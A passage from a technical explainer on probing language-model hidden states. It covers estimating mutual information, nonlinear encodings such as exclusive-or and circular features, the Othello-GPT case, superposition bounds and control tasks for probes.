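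The vectors can be much closer on unusual text. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that the two final vectors get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, if the effect of position fades with distance. In the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the difference approached the limit of machine precision after about 50 repeated digits. The vectors took longer to get this close when the digits varied, and adding a comma after every third digit kept them well apart.

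This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, since the vectors differ at every finite length if the arithmetic is exact. For long strings of ones, the text determines the concept "the number of ones is even", and I(C;R) is 1 bit in exact arithmetic. At 16-bit precision, however, the last vector may be the same for 80 ones and 81, which would lose that information. There is no reason to expect such a loss for the concept "the text is a question" on ordinary sentences. The loss is more of a concern for long inputs than short ones, because von Strauss found that for the least sensitive pairs of prompts, the last vector moves less per changed token as prompts grow from 16 to 512 tokens.

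### Noise shows how fine the encoding is

Two vectors can remain distinct after rounding and still be too close for any practical probe to tell apart. If a single coordinate encodes a balanced yes/no concept as 0 for "no" and 0.001 for "yes", the mutual information is 1 bit. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the coordinate reduces the mutual information to about 0.002 bits, and the best possible classifier is then right only 52% of the time. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.0001 instead, the mutual information would stay at almost 1 bit.

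*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) used noise to explain why earlier studies had reported that the information between a network's input X and its layers falls during training, as if the network were compressing its input. This information cannot fall in a network without randomness and with strictly increasing activation functions. It is constant at H(X) for almost any weights if X takes finitely many values, and infinite if X is continuous. The earlier studies had sorted each neuron's output into bins before measuring, and the apparent changes came from the bins. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the measured information rose towards a constant 8.3 nats, the entropy of the 4,096 inputs in the dataset. The binned figure had tracked how tightly the network clusters inputs of the same class.

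Goldfeld and colleagues proposed adding Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron as part of the network's own operation. The mutual information then becomes roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that an observer can still tell apart through the noise, so it reflects the layout of the vectors. The result depends on the amount of noise, and they recommend choosing the level by the network's performance. Their digit classifier made about 50 errors on validation images without noise, 51 when trained with noise of 0.1, and 2,200 with noise of 0.5.

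For a concept with a few possible values, I(C;R) cannot be infinite, because it is at most H(C). But it can stay at H(C) for the same reason that I(X;R) stays at H(X). A researcher can test for this by adding noise to the saved activations and estimating I(C;R) again. The noise should be small enough that adding it at that layer leaves the network's output nearly unchanged. If most of the information disappears, it was in variations too fine for the rest of the network to depend on, and a probe is unlikely to find it.

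### Estimates that are high by mistake

Most mutual information figures are estimated from data, and an estimate can be high even when the true value is zero. Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 different texts through a model and labels each by flipping a coin. The labels have nothing to do with the texts, so I(C;R) is zero. She estimates it by counting, using the observed proportion of each label at each vector in place of p(c|r). Every vector occurs once, with one label, so the observed proportion of that label is always 100%. The estimated H(C|R) is therefore zero, and the estimated mutual information is 1 bit.

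Since different texts nearly always have different vectors, counting gives H(C) for any concept, at any layer of any language model. (If the 10,000 texts were the only ones that existed, 1 bit would be correct, but then there would be no new texts on which to test a probe.)

Sorting the coordinates into bins helps only if many texts share a cell. Two bins for each of 4,096 coordinates make 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells, so almost every text will still be alone in its cell. With ten coordinates, there are 1,024 cells and about ten texts in each, which reduces the spurious information to about 0.08 bits if the texts spread evenly. Bins can also be too wide. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) illustrates that if a bin is wider than the spacing between clusters, most points fall into one bin and the estimate is close to zero. The same data can give almost any estimate between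 zero and H(C), depending on the bin width.

Shuffling the labels among the texts and running the estimator again detects the worst of this bias. The true information is then zero, so any substantial estimate comes from the method.

Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid bins by using distances. One version for labelled data finds, for each vector, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour with the same label, and then counts the neighbours of either label within that distance. Call that count m. For a balanced yes/no concept, the estimate is roughly

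1 + average of log₂(k/m) bits.

If all the close neighbours share the vector's label, m equals k and the estimate is 1 bit. If the labels are mixed at random, m is about 2k and the estimate is zero.

Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, note that nearest-neighbour estimators of mutual information scale poorly to high-dimensional data. In a vector with thousands of coordinates, most of the distance between two texts may reflect their topic and length, so the nearest neighbours give little information about the concept and the estimate is too low. The estimate can be too high if the dataset contains near-duplicates with the same label, such as dozens of sentences from one template. Multiplying one coordinate by 1,000 can also change the estimate, although the true mutual information stays the same.

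Mutual information is hard to estimate even under favourable conditions. Goldfeld and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the noise in their networks and could generate as many samples as their compute allowed. For one experiment, their error bound required 4 billion samples, although 4 million were enough in practice.

### Estimators that train a function

Variational estimators train a function to maximise a lower bound on the mutual information. The simplest uses the bound from the first section, H(C) minus a classifier's cross-entropy. Pimentel and colleagues estimated I(C;R) this way, with the strongest classifiers they could train. If a high figure comes from this method, and the cross-entropy was measured on texts the classifier never saw, someone has already trained a good probe on that representation, and the researcher can compare it with her own piece by piece. If the cross-entropy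 was measured on the training texts, the figure is unusable, because the classifier may have memorised their labels.

A second kind trains a function f to give high scores to true pairs of label and vector and low scores to mismatched pairs. It rests on an inequality by Donsker and Varadhan:

I(C;R) ≥ average of f over true pairs − ln(average of e^f over mismatched pairs),

with the result in nats. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, explain what goes wrong with a finite sample. A few rare pairs with very high scores can dominate the average of e^f, and a sample is likely to miss them. At worst, f gives a score F to every true pair in the sample and 0 to every mismatched one. The estimate is then F, and nothing limits how large F can be. MINE, a popular estimator, uses this bound, and McAllester and Stratos found an error in the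 published proof that it needs only a moderate number of samples. An estimate above H(C) is a sure sign of trouble.

Contrastive estimators are safer in this respect. They pose a multiple-choice question: given one member of a pair, pick its true partner from N candidates. The estimate is

average of log₂ [ e^f(true partner) / (mean of e^f over all N candidates) ].

The true partner is one of the N candidates, so the mean in the denominator is at least 1/N of the numerator. The fraction therefore cannot exceed N, and the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N bits, however high the true mutual information is. With 256 candidates the limit is 8 bits, so an estimate of 7.9 bits has probably been held down by the limit, and the true value is probably higher.

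McAllester and Stratos proved that every method faces a similar limit. Suppose a method turns N samples into a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then, for N of at least 50, its output will with high probability be no more than

2 ln N + 5 nats.

The reason resembles the birthday problem. N samples with no repeats could come from a distribution with infinitely many values or from one with only a few times N² values, and the samples look the same in both cases. The second distribution has an entropy of only about 2 ln N plus a constant. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so a method that is valid for every distribution must allow for mutual information that low.

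With 10,000 samples, the limit is 23.4 nats, or 34 bits. This is a severe restriction when measuring the information between a representation and a whole text, which may be hundreds of bits. A guarantee of 200 bits would require about 10²⁹ samples. The limit hardly matters for a yes/no concept, where I(C;R) cannot exceed 1 bit, or even for 1,024 equally likely topics, where the maximum is 10 bits. H(C) is also easy to estimate when each label occurs many times, so only H(C|R) remains difficult.

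Mutual information can still be hard to measure when the concept has few values. The theorem doesn't rule out a guaranteed lower bound close to 1 bit from 10,000 texts, but getting one requires finding a function that predicts the labels of new texts. If the representation scrambles the concept badly enough, every practical lower bound will stay near zero.

### Matching the figure to what the probe reads

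A correct figure can be for the wrong variable. Published values are often for I(X;R), the information about the input, like the 8.3 nats in Goldfeld and colleagues' experiment. That is about 12 bits, while a yes/no concept can account for at most 1 bit. Even when the figure is for the concept, it may have been computed from vectors that differ from the probe's in position, layer or pooling.

Token position matters most in decoder-only models, where the vector at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. So the vector at "tomorrow" is identical in "You're coming tomorrow?" and "You're coming tomorrow." On a balanced set of such pairs, the vector at the punctuation mark carries 1 bit about whether the text is a question, and the vector one token earlier carries none. A mutual information figure computed from all positions, or from the last one, therefore doesn't show how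 accurate a probe on the earlier vector will be. In a batch padded to equal length, the last position may hold padding rather than the end of the text, so it's worth checking which token the code selects.

Probing for some concepts requires more than one vector. When Pimentel and colleagues probed for the grammatical relation between two words, they gave the probe both words' vectors, concatenated. A probe given only one word's vector would have had to extract the other word's identity and role from it.

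The theorem applies to the last token only in layers where attention has already brought in information from the other tokens. Before the first attention step, that token's vector depends only on the token itself and perhaps its position, so texts of the same length that end in the same token share a vector, whatever came before.

Pooling combines the vectors of many tokens into one, usually by averaging. By the data-processing inequality, this can lose information but not add it. Suppose two tokens have the vectors u and v, and the concept is whether u comes first. The sequence of vectors carries 1 bit about the concept, but the average is (u + v)/2 in either order and carries no information about it. In a transformer, the two averages are unlikely to be exactly equal, because a token's vector also reflects its position and context. More commonly, averaging dilutes the signal. If one token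 in 500 reveals the concept, averaging divides its contribution by 500, while the random variation of the other tokens shrinks only by a factor of about √500, or 22, if they vary independently. Relative to that variation, the signal is about 22 times weaker than at the original token.

Averaging can also help a probe. If every token carries weak evidence of the concept, as it might when the concept is the language of a text, the evidence adds up and the variation between tokens averages out. A probe may therefore be more accurate on the pooled vector than on the last token's vector, even if the pooled vector contains less information.

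The researcher should also check how the vectors are processed between the network and the probe. Subtracting the mean and rescaling the coordinates are invertible, so they preserve mutual information. Mutual information can fall if she keeps only the first 50 principal components or scales each vector to length 1, because these steps are not invertible. To rule out a mismatch, she can run the estimator on the same saved array of vectors and labels that she gives to the probe.

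## Testing whether the concept is encoded nonlinearly

If the mutual information figure is still high after these checks, the information is in the vectors, and a linear probe may fail because no linear function can extract it accurately. In that case, the linear family has a large approximation error, which neither more examples nor better training will reduce. The simplest case is a concept that depends on comparing two things the network stores.

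### Two signs and a comparison

Suppose a model answers prompts in English or French, and the concept is "the reply is in the same language as the prompt". Let a be +1 for an English prompt and −1 for a French one, and let b record the language of the reply in the same way. All four combinations are equally common. The representation stores both signs linearly:

R = μ + a u + b v,

where μ, u and v are fixed vectors, and u and v point along different lines. One linear probe can read a perfectly, and another can read b. The concept C is "a equals b". Logicians call its opposite, "a differs from b", exclusive-or or XOR, and a probe finds both equally hard because one is the other with the labels swapped.

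R determines both signs and therefore C, so I(C;R) is 1 bit. Either sign alone carries no information about C. For example, if the prompt is English, the reply is equally likely to be English or French, so the probability that the two languages match is still 1/2.

A linear function of R is also a linear function of a and b, so the score that a logistic regression computes before squashing must have the form t + w₁a + w₂b. Its values at the four corners are:

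| a | b | Same language? | Linear score | Product ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | t + w₁ + w₂ | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | t − w₁ − w₂ | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | t + w₁ − w₂ | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | t − w₁ + w₂ | −1 |

For any weights, the two "yes" scores average t, and so do the two "no" scores. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so moving two scores apart while keeping their average fixed can only raise their mean loss. The best weights are therefore w₁ = w₂ = 0, and with balanced labels the best t is also 0. The best linear probe predicts 0.5 for every text and has a loss of 1 bit, which is all approximation error.

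A flat boundary can still get three of the four corners right. The rule "yes if a + b − 1 is positive" predicts yes only when both languages are English, so it is wrong only when both are French, and its accuracy is 75%. Logistic regression minimises log loss, not the number of errors, so it doesn't settle on this rule. With a + b − 1 as the score, each correct corner has a log loss of 0.45 bits, but the French–French corner has a score of −3 and a log loss of 4.4 bits. The average is 1.44 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from guessing. Shrinking the weights brings the average down towards 1 bit but never below it.

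In a real sample the four corners are never exactly equally common, so the fitted weights are tiny rather than zero, and which corners the probe classifies correctly depends on chance. Held-out log loss is a more stable measure than accuracy because it stays at about 1 bit.

The product ab solves the task because it is +1 at both "yes" corners and −1 at both "no" corners. Using 10ab as the score gives a loss below 0.0001 bits. Both a and b are linear functions of the coordinates of R, so ab is a polynomial of degree 2, a weighted sum of terms like r₁r₂ and r₃² plus a linear part. A logistic regression that receives these products of coordinates as extra inputs can therefore represent ab.

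A linear probe's score depends on how common each combination is. If only 5% of the conversations were entirely in French, the "both English" rule would be right 95% of the time. A linear probe may therefore score well by relying on the common combinations, without detecting the comparison at all.

### What degree a concept needs

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) created artificial data with this structure by mapping two random signs into 64 dimensions. The probes had to predict whether the signs were equal. Over five random seeds, linear probes averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.501, while probes with all the degree-2 terms reached 1.000.

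Lee and Kondor also gave a reason for measuring nonlinearity by polynomial degree. A network's coordinates are partly arbitrary because a later layer can compensate for a rotation or a shift, so whether a concept counts as accessible shouldn't depend on them. They proved that if a finite-dimensional linear space of scoring functions stays the same under every invertible linear change of coordinates and every shift, then it consists of all polynomials up to some degree, or contains only zero. Linear probes are the degree-1 case. Probes limited to fifty selected products of coordinates don't form such a space, because a change of coordinates can turn those fifty products into many others.

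Some concepts need a probe of degree higher than 2. Lee and Kondor placed 2N points evenly around a circle and gave them alternating labels. With N = 2, this is the exclusive-or square again. For each N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 stayed at chance, while probes of degree N were right on 98.5% to 99.5% of new points. On a circle, a polynomial of degree N − 1 can change sign at most 2(N − 1) times, but the alternating labels require 2N changes, so more training examples cannot make a probe of degree N − 1 fit them.

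For a test on language models, they gave Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, two small open models, sentences such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." Linear probes on the last token read each of the three truth values perfectly at all six layers tested in each model. Lee and Kondor then fitted polynomials to the scores of those three probes and recorded the lowest degree that reached an AUC of 0.99:

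| Concept | Lowest degree that worked |
|---|---|
| A and B are both true | 1 |
| All three are true | 1 |
| At least two of the three are true | 1 |
| Exactly one of A and B is true | 2 |
| An odd number of the three are true | 3 |

The result was the same at every tested layer of both models. On the last concept, degree-1 probes scored between 0.42 and 0.48, degree-2 probes no more than 0.68, and degree-3 probes at least 0.999.

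This is limited evidence about the hidden states, because the polynomials took only three scores as input. Each score is a nearly perfect copy of one truth value, so the logic of the concept determines the polynomial degree required. A linear probe on the whole vector might do better, because the network may have computed the comparison and stored the answer along another direction.

A network could make the concept linearly readable with only two neurons. Many networks use the function ReLU(x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If a and b are each 1 or −1, the outputs of ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(−a − b) sum to 2 when the signs are equal and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe on the next layer could read the concept. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a single ReLU layer to make every pairwise "and" among 100 inputs linearly readable when only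 three inputs were active at a time. In the learned solution, each neuron contributed to every pair. For any two inputs with values of 0 or 1, each neuron had either a small positive or a larger negative weight on each input, which made four types of neuron. A suitable weighted sum of the four types gave "and", and other weighted sums give exclusive-or or any other function of the two inputs. The experiment shows that one layer is enough, but Newgas trained the layer for exactly this task, so it doesn't show which comparisons an ordinary language model makes. An easy first step for a researcher is to run the linear probe on a few later layers.

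### Comparisons in practice

Agreement between subject and verb is a comparison of the same kind, since it holds when both are singular or both plural. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties such as number, tense and part of speech, and applied them to a subject and a verb. Second-stage classifiers then had to decide from the 60 resulting scores whether the two words agreed. One classifier was linear. Another used every product of two scores. A third used a single product of two learned linear functions, plus a linear part. Their AUCs were:

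| Model | Linear | All products | One learned product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The classifier with a single product scored 16.8 to 20.0 points higher than the linear classifier. It also beat the classifier with every product, which includes that one, because the larger classifier fitted its training data almost perfectly and generalised less well. The linear classifier was well above chance, probably because singular words are more common than plural ones, which makes some combinations of subject and verb number more frequent than others. The subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the network could not compare them. In an ordinary sentence, the network may have compared them by the time it reaches the verb, and a linear probe on the verb's vector could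 then succeed.

Lee and Kondor defined a policy mismatch as a chatbot answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one, so detecting it means comparing the prompt's risk with the response's refusal. A linear classifier on scores for risk and refusal had an AUC of 0.906, and one that also used the product of the two scores had an AUC of 0.976. Someone who saw only the linear classifier's result would have little reason to suspect that it was missing a simple nonlinear term.

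Including products of coordinates doesn't make a probe more accurate for every concept. In Pythia-70m, a linear probe for whether a word is singular or plural had a balanced accuracy of 0.919, and a probe with all the products of coordinates had 0.917.

### Concepts arranged in a circle

A concept with several values may lie along a curve. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in calendar order around one circle and the months around another. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. They grouped entries with similar directions and examined the part of the activations that each group rebuilt. They called a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its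 coordinates could split it into statistically independent parts or parts that are never active together. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that these models use them for sums like "two days after Monday".

The encoding is linear in the sense that the circle lies in a flat, low-dimensional part of the activation space, but nonlinear in the sense that no single direction encodes the day.

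Whether a linear probe works depends on the label. If the days of the week are seven evenly spaced points on a circle, a straight line can separate any one day from the rest, so a linear probe can detect Wednesday. It can also detect the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. But the label "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" changes sign six times around the circle, so by the counting argument above it needs a probe of degree 3. A linear regression that predicts the day as a number from 1 to 7 also does poorly. Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but six apart as numbers, and the best linear fit explains only about 66% of the variance. Predicting the sine and cosine of the day's angle instead avoids this problem.

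The probe fails in these ways if the circle is all it has to work with. But in a vector with thousands of coordinates, the seven days probably also differ slightly in other directions. If their vectors differ in at least six independent directions, a flat boundary can separate any group of days from the rest. A probe may not be able to find such small differences under the variation from text to text, and it can't if the researcher has first reduced the activations to the two principal components that show the circle.

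The points between two days on a circle also need not represent times in between, such as late on Monday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found seven separate clusters with almost nothing between them. Adding a time of day moved a weekday's vector by at most 6 degrees around the circle, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between adjacent days, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. The vectors varied with clock time mainly along a direction almost perpendicular to the circle. A probe for the hour that used only the position on the circle would therefore miss most of the information, although a linear probe on the whole vector might find it easily.

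*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists other shapes, such as spirals for numbers in several language models and concentric, onion-like layers for a token's position in a recurrent network. If a concept depends on distance from a centre, no flat boundary separates the inner layers from the outer ones, but a quadratic probe can separate them because the squared distance is a sum of degree-2 terms.

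### The Othello network and the choice of label

The Othello network is the best-known case of a concept that looked nonlinear because of how researchers had labelled it. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the list of moves, and its predicted next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

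Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error of at least 20% on the trained network, little better than the 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer had an error as low as 1.7% on the trained network but about 25% on the random one, so they weren't simply working out the board from the list of moves. The researchers also edited activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on that board. They concluded that the network had a nonlinear representation of the board.

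In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found a simpler description of how Othello-GPT represents the board after noticing neurons that were active on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another when the move number was odd, and to the reverse when it was even. The network predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so the relevant property of a disc is whether it belongs to the player about to move. Nanda trained linear probes on only the odd moves or only the even moves, and they were almost perfect.

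Disc color is again an exclusive-or. Let a be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let b be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when a equals b. Since b changes with every move, the direction that encodes "black" reverses with every move, and the two directions cancel when a linear probe is trained on all moves together. Nanda called this "a pathological example for linear probes" and guessed that the nonlinear probe had learned to compute the exclusive-or.

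Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the labels directly. These were the best accuracies across the layers:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" into "black" or "white" and back. If R also contains whose turn it is, both sets of labels have the same uncertainty given R, so missing information can't explain the gap of about 25 points between the two linear probes.

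Even the 75% was less impressive than it looks. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the probes on the released network and compared them with a baseline that uses where discs have been placed but ignores the flips. The linear probe for black and white scored 0.745, below that baseline. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", the linear probe scored 0.986 and the nonlinear probe 0.985, so nonlinearity didn't help once the labels suited the encoding.

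Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. They changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the corresponding vector to the activations, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 with more complicated edits based on a nonlinear probe. A linear probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't use the direction it finds. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a similar linear encoding in a network with only one layer, but editing the activations along it showed that the network did not use the encoding to choose its next move.

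A claim that a concept "is encoded nonlinearly" is incomplete unless it specifies the exact label being predicted. Li and colleagues were right that no linear probe could decode black and white from all moves together, but their probes could not have shown them that a closely related concept was encoded linearly.

### Features that crowd one another

In the cases so far, the label combines stored features in a way that no linear function can match. A linear probe can also fail on a feature that has its own direction in the representation, because other features interfere with it.

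Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often run together. Linear representation is a claim about how the network builds the vector. Each feature i has a value zᵢ for a given text and a fixed direction aᵢ, and the vector is their sum:

R = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m.

Features are linearly accessible from a representation R if, for every feature i, there is a probe vector bᵢ such that the dot product bᵢ·R is within a small tolerance ε of the feature's value zᵢ.

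A representation can determine a feature that a linear probe cannot read accurately. Suppose a representation stores three binary (0 or 1) features in a single number, r = z₁ + 2z₂ + 4z₃. This encoding is linear, and r determines all three features because each combination gives a different number from 0 to 7. A linear probe can read z₃ by checking whether r is at least 4. But z₁ is 1 exactly when r is odd, and a linear probe on a single number can only apply a cutoff. If the eight values are equally common, the best cutoff predicts z₁ correctly for five of them, even though r carries a full bit of information about z₁.

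Language models probably need to store far more features than they have coordinates, an arrangement known as superposition. Only a few features are active in any one text, which makes it workable. Multiplying out the probe's reading shows the cost:

bᵢ·R = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + sum over the other features of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ).

The last term is interference, the amount that other active features add to or subtract from the reading. A good choice of probe vector can reduce it. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). A probe that uses the cat direction gives 0.6 for a happy text without a cat. The probe vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", because it is perpendicular to the happy direction. With more features than dimensions, though, no set of probe vectors can remove all the interference.

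Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions d are enough to store m features if at most k are active at once. Earlier work on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, had already answered this for nonlinear readers. A number of dimensions of order

k log(m/k)

is enough. The reader looks for the set of feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the observed vector. For linear readers, Garg and colleagues proved that order k² log m is enough and that order

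(k²/log k) log(m/k)

is necessary. In both cases m appears only inside a logarithm, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The difference is in k. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions a nonlinear reader needs and nearly quadruples those a linear reader needs.

The k² factor is easiest to see in the construction that proves the upper bound. If every pair of directions has a dot product below ε/k, then k active features can interfere by at most ε in total. The largest dot product among m random directions is of order √(log m/d), so making it smaller than ε/k requires d of order k² log m.

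The proof that no other arrangement does much better starts with an m × m table of every dot product bᵢ·aⱼ. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to respond to its own feature. The table comes from vectors in d dimensions, so its rank is at most d, and a theorem of Alon shows that a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have a sizeable entry elsewhere. The same is true for any large group of features, so every large group contains a pair that interferes. A graph connecting each interfering pair therefore has no large unconnected group. By Turán's theorem, such a graph must have many edges, so some probe must receive interference from at least 2k features. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction. A text that activates those k together moves the reading by more than ε, and the probe fails.

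The bound assumes that every probe must work on every possible combination of k features. If the representation has too few dimensions, some feature must be misread on some combination, but that combination may never occur in real text. A researcher testing one concept on a sample of ordinary texts therefore can't use the theorem to show that the concept is linearly inaccessible. Garg and colleagues extend the theorem to yes/no features, where a linear classifier only has to separate yes from no, so adding a bias and a threshold doesn't avoid the bound.

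Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gives a more relevant guarantee. It fixes the set of k active features and draws the directions at random, and then asks how often any reading is off by more than ε. When nothing but interference disturbs the readings, the chance is at most δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

Here k appears only once. The interfering contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so k of them add up to about √k times the size of one, rather than the k times they would reach if they all had the same sign. With 100,000 features, 20 of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 2,700 dimensions, fewer than the 4,096 of Llama-3.1-8B. The pairwise argument above would require about 88,000 dimensions to protect random directions against every set of 20 active features.

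On this account, crowding alone should seldom ruin a linear probe on typical texts, but a trained network doesn't choose its directions at random. Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. This helps a probe on familiar combinations but may mislead it on "Christmas in July". Both theorems also assume that activations are sparse sums of feature directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer some support for this assumption in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained sparse autoencoders of increasing size on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features found with a dictionary of roughly 4,000 entries reappeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries.

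Crowding and exclusive-or should produce different probe results. A linear probe does no better than chance on an exclusive-or with balanced corners. Under crowding, it is usually right but makes more mistakes as more features become active, so its loss should be higher on long texts about several subjects than on short, simple ones. The nonlinear methods that overcome this interference estimate the other active features and subtract their contributions, and adding a few product terms to a probe is a poor substitute. A probe also starts without the feature directions that the theory of nonlinear recovery assumes are known.

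### Adding products and changing the label

To test for a low-degree encoding, the researcher fits her linear probe, recalibrates it and records its log loss on held-out texts. She then adds products of coordinates to the probe's inputs and measures the loss on the same texts. If the loss falls from 0.9 bits to 0.5, and the linear probe had enough examples and trained properly, then linear probes miss at least 0.4 bits of the information the representation contains about the concept.

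A vector with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million products and squares, too many to fit from an ordinary set of labels. There are a few ways to use fewer:

- Keep the first 64 principal components, which leaves 2,080 products. The signs to be compared may lie outside these components, so a failure here is weak evidence. In Pythia-410m, this kind of probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.855 on singular and plural words, against 0.929 for a plain linear probe on the full vector.
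- Learn one product of two linear functions, as Lee and Kondor did for agreement. It has only about three times as many weights as a linear probe, but training can settle on a bad solution, and they kept the best of 30 to 50 random starts.
- Train linear probes for the suspected ingredients, such as the language of the prompt and the language of the reply, and multiply their scores. This needs labels for the ingredients and a guess about what they are.

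If the loss doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret. The concept may need terms of a higher degree, as "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" does on a circle, or it may be an exclusive-or of many features, which almost any probe would struggle to learn. The extra terms may also have overfitted. The researcher can check what her test can detect by creating a new label from the same data. She takes two concepts that linear probes already read well, such as "the text is a question" and "the text mentions a number", and labels each text by whether the two answers match. If the linear probe fails on this label and the quadratic probe succeeds with the same number of examples, the test can detect an exclusive-or of that strength. If both fail, the earlier negative result is little evidence against a nonlinear encoding. If both succeed, the network already encodes the comparison linearly, and she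 needs a different pair.

The other test is to look for a variable that reverses the encoding, as the turn did in Othello. She divides the texts by a candidate variable, such as who is speaking or whether the sentence is negated, and fits a separate linear probe to each part. If both probes are accurate and their weight vectors point in roughly opposite directions, the network stores a relative version of the concept. Nanda saw this pattern when a probe trained on one player's moves worked reasonably well on the other player's after its output was flipped. Dividing the data only doubles the number of weights, so this test needs far fewer examples than a full set of products does.

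Dividing the texts by a variable can add information that R lacks. If the Othello network's vector had recorded which discs were "mine" but not whose turn it was, R would have contained almost no information about which discs were black or white. Separate probes for odd and even moves would still have predicted the colours almost perfectly, because the split supplied the turn. A researcher should therefore check that a probe can also predict the dividing variable from R before counting the gain as information R already held.

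## Choosing how powerful the probe may be

Adding products of coordinates or hidden layers widens the probe family, which never increases the approximation error. Even so, language researchers argued in 2019 and 2020 over whether weaker probes are preferable. Their argument matters to someone whose linear probe has performed poorly, because it affects what she could conclude if a stronger one succeeded.

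### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues reasoned from the inequality in the first section, where a probe's gain over the base rate falls short of I(C;R) by the KL term. The probe with the lowest loss on new data, whatever its size, has the smallest KL term and so gives the tightest bound. On this view, using only linear probes loosens the bound without any benefit.

Following their own advice, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural networks of varying size for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They probed a multilingual BERT for parts of speech in eleven languages and compared it with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. If BERT's vector determines the word, it carries at least as much information about the part of speech as the fastText vector, so the true value of BERT's information minus fastText's cannot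 be negative. Yet the estimated difference was negative in six of the eleven languages. In Turkish, the estimated remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the negative estimates to the finite training data. Choosing a powerful probe family reduces the approximation error but does not remove the rest of the KL term.

### Control tasks

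*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses the opposite mistake. Given enough examples, an expressive probe can learn any task from any representation that preserves the input, so a high score may reflect the probe's training more than the network's.

They proposed to measure this with a control task, which has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task but random answers. For parts of speech, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might get tag 17 in every sentence. The network wasn't trained on these tags, but a probe can learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The highest possible accuracy on the control task is roughly the share of test words that also occur in the probe's training data. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real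 task minus its accuracy on the control task.

These were the results on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so Hewitt and Liang suspected that the small gain on the real task came from the probe's expressiveness. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to limit probes, but it didn't reliably raise selectivity.

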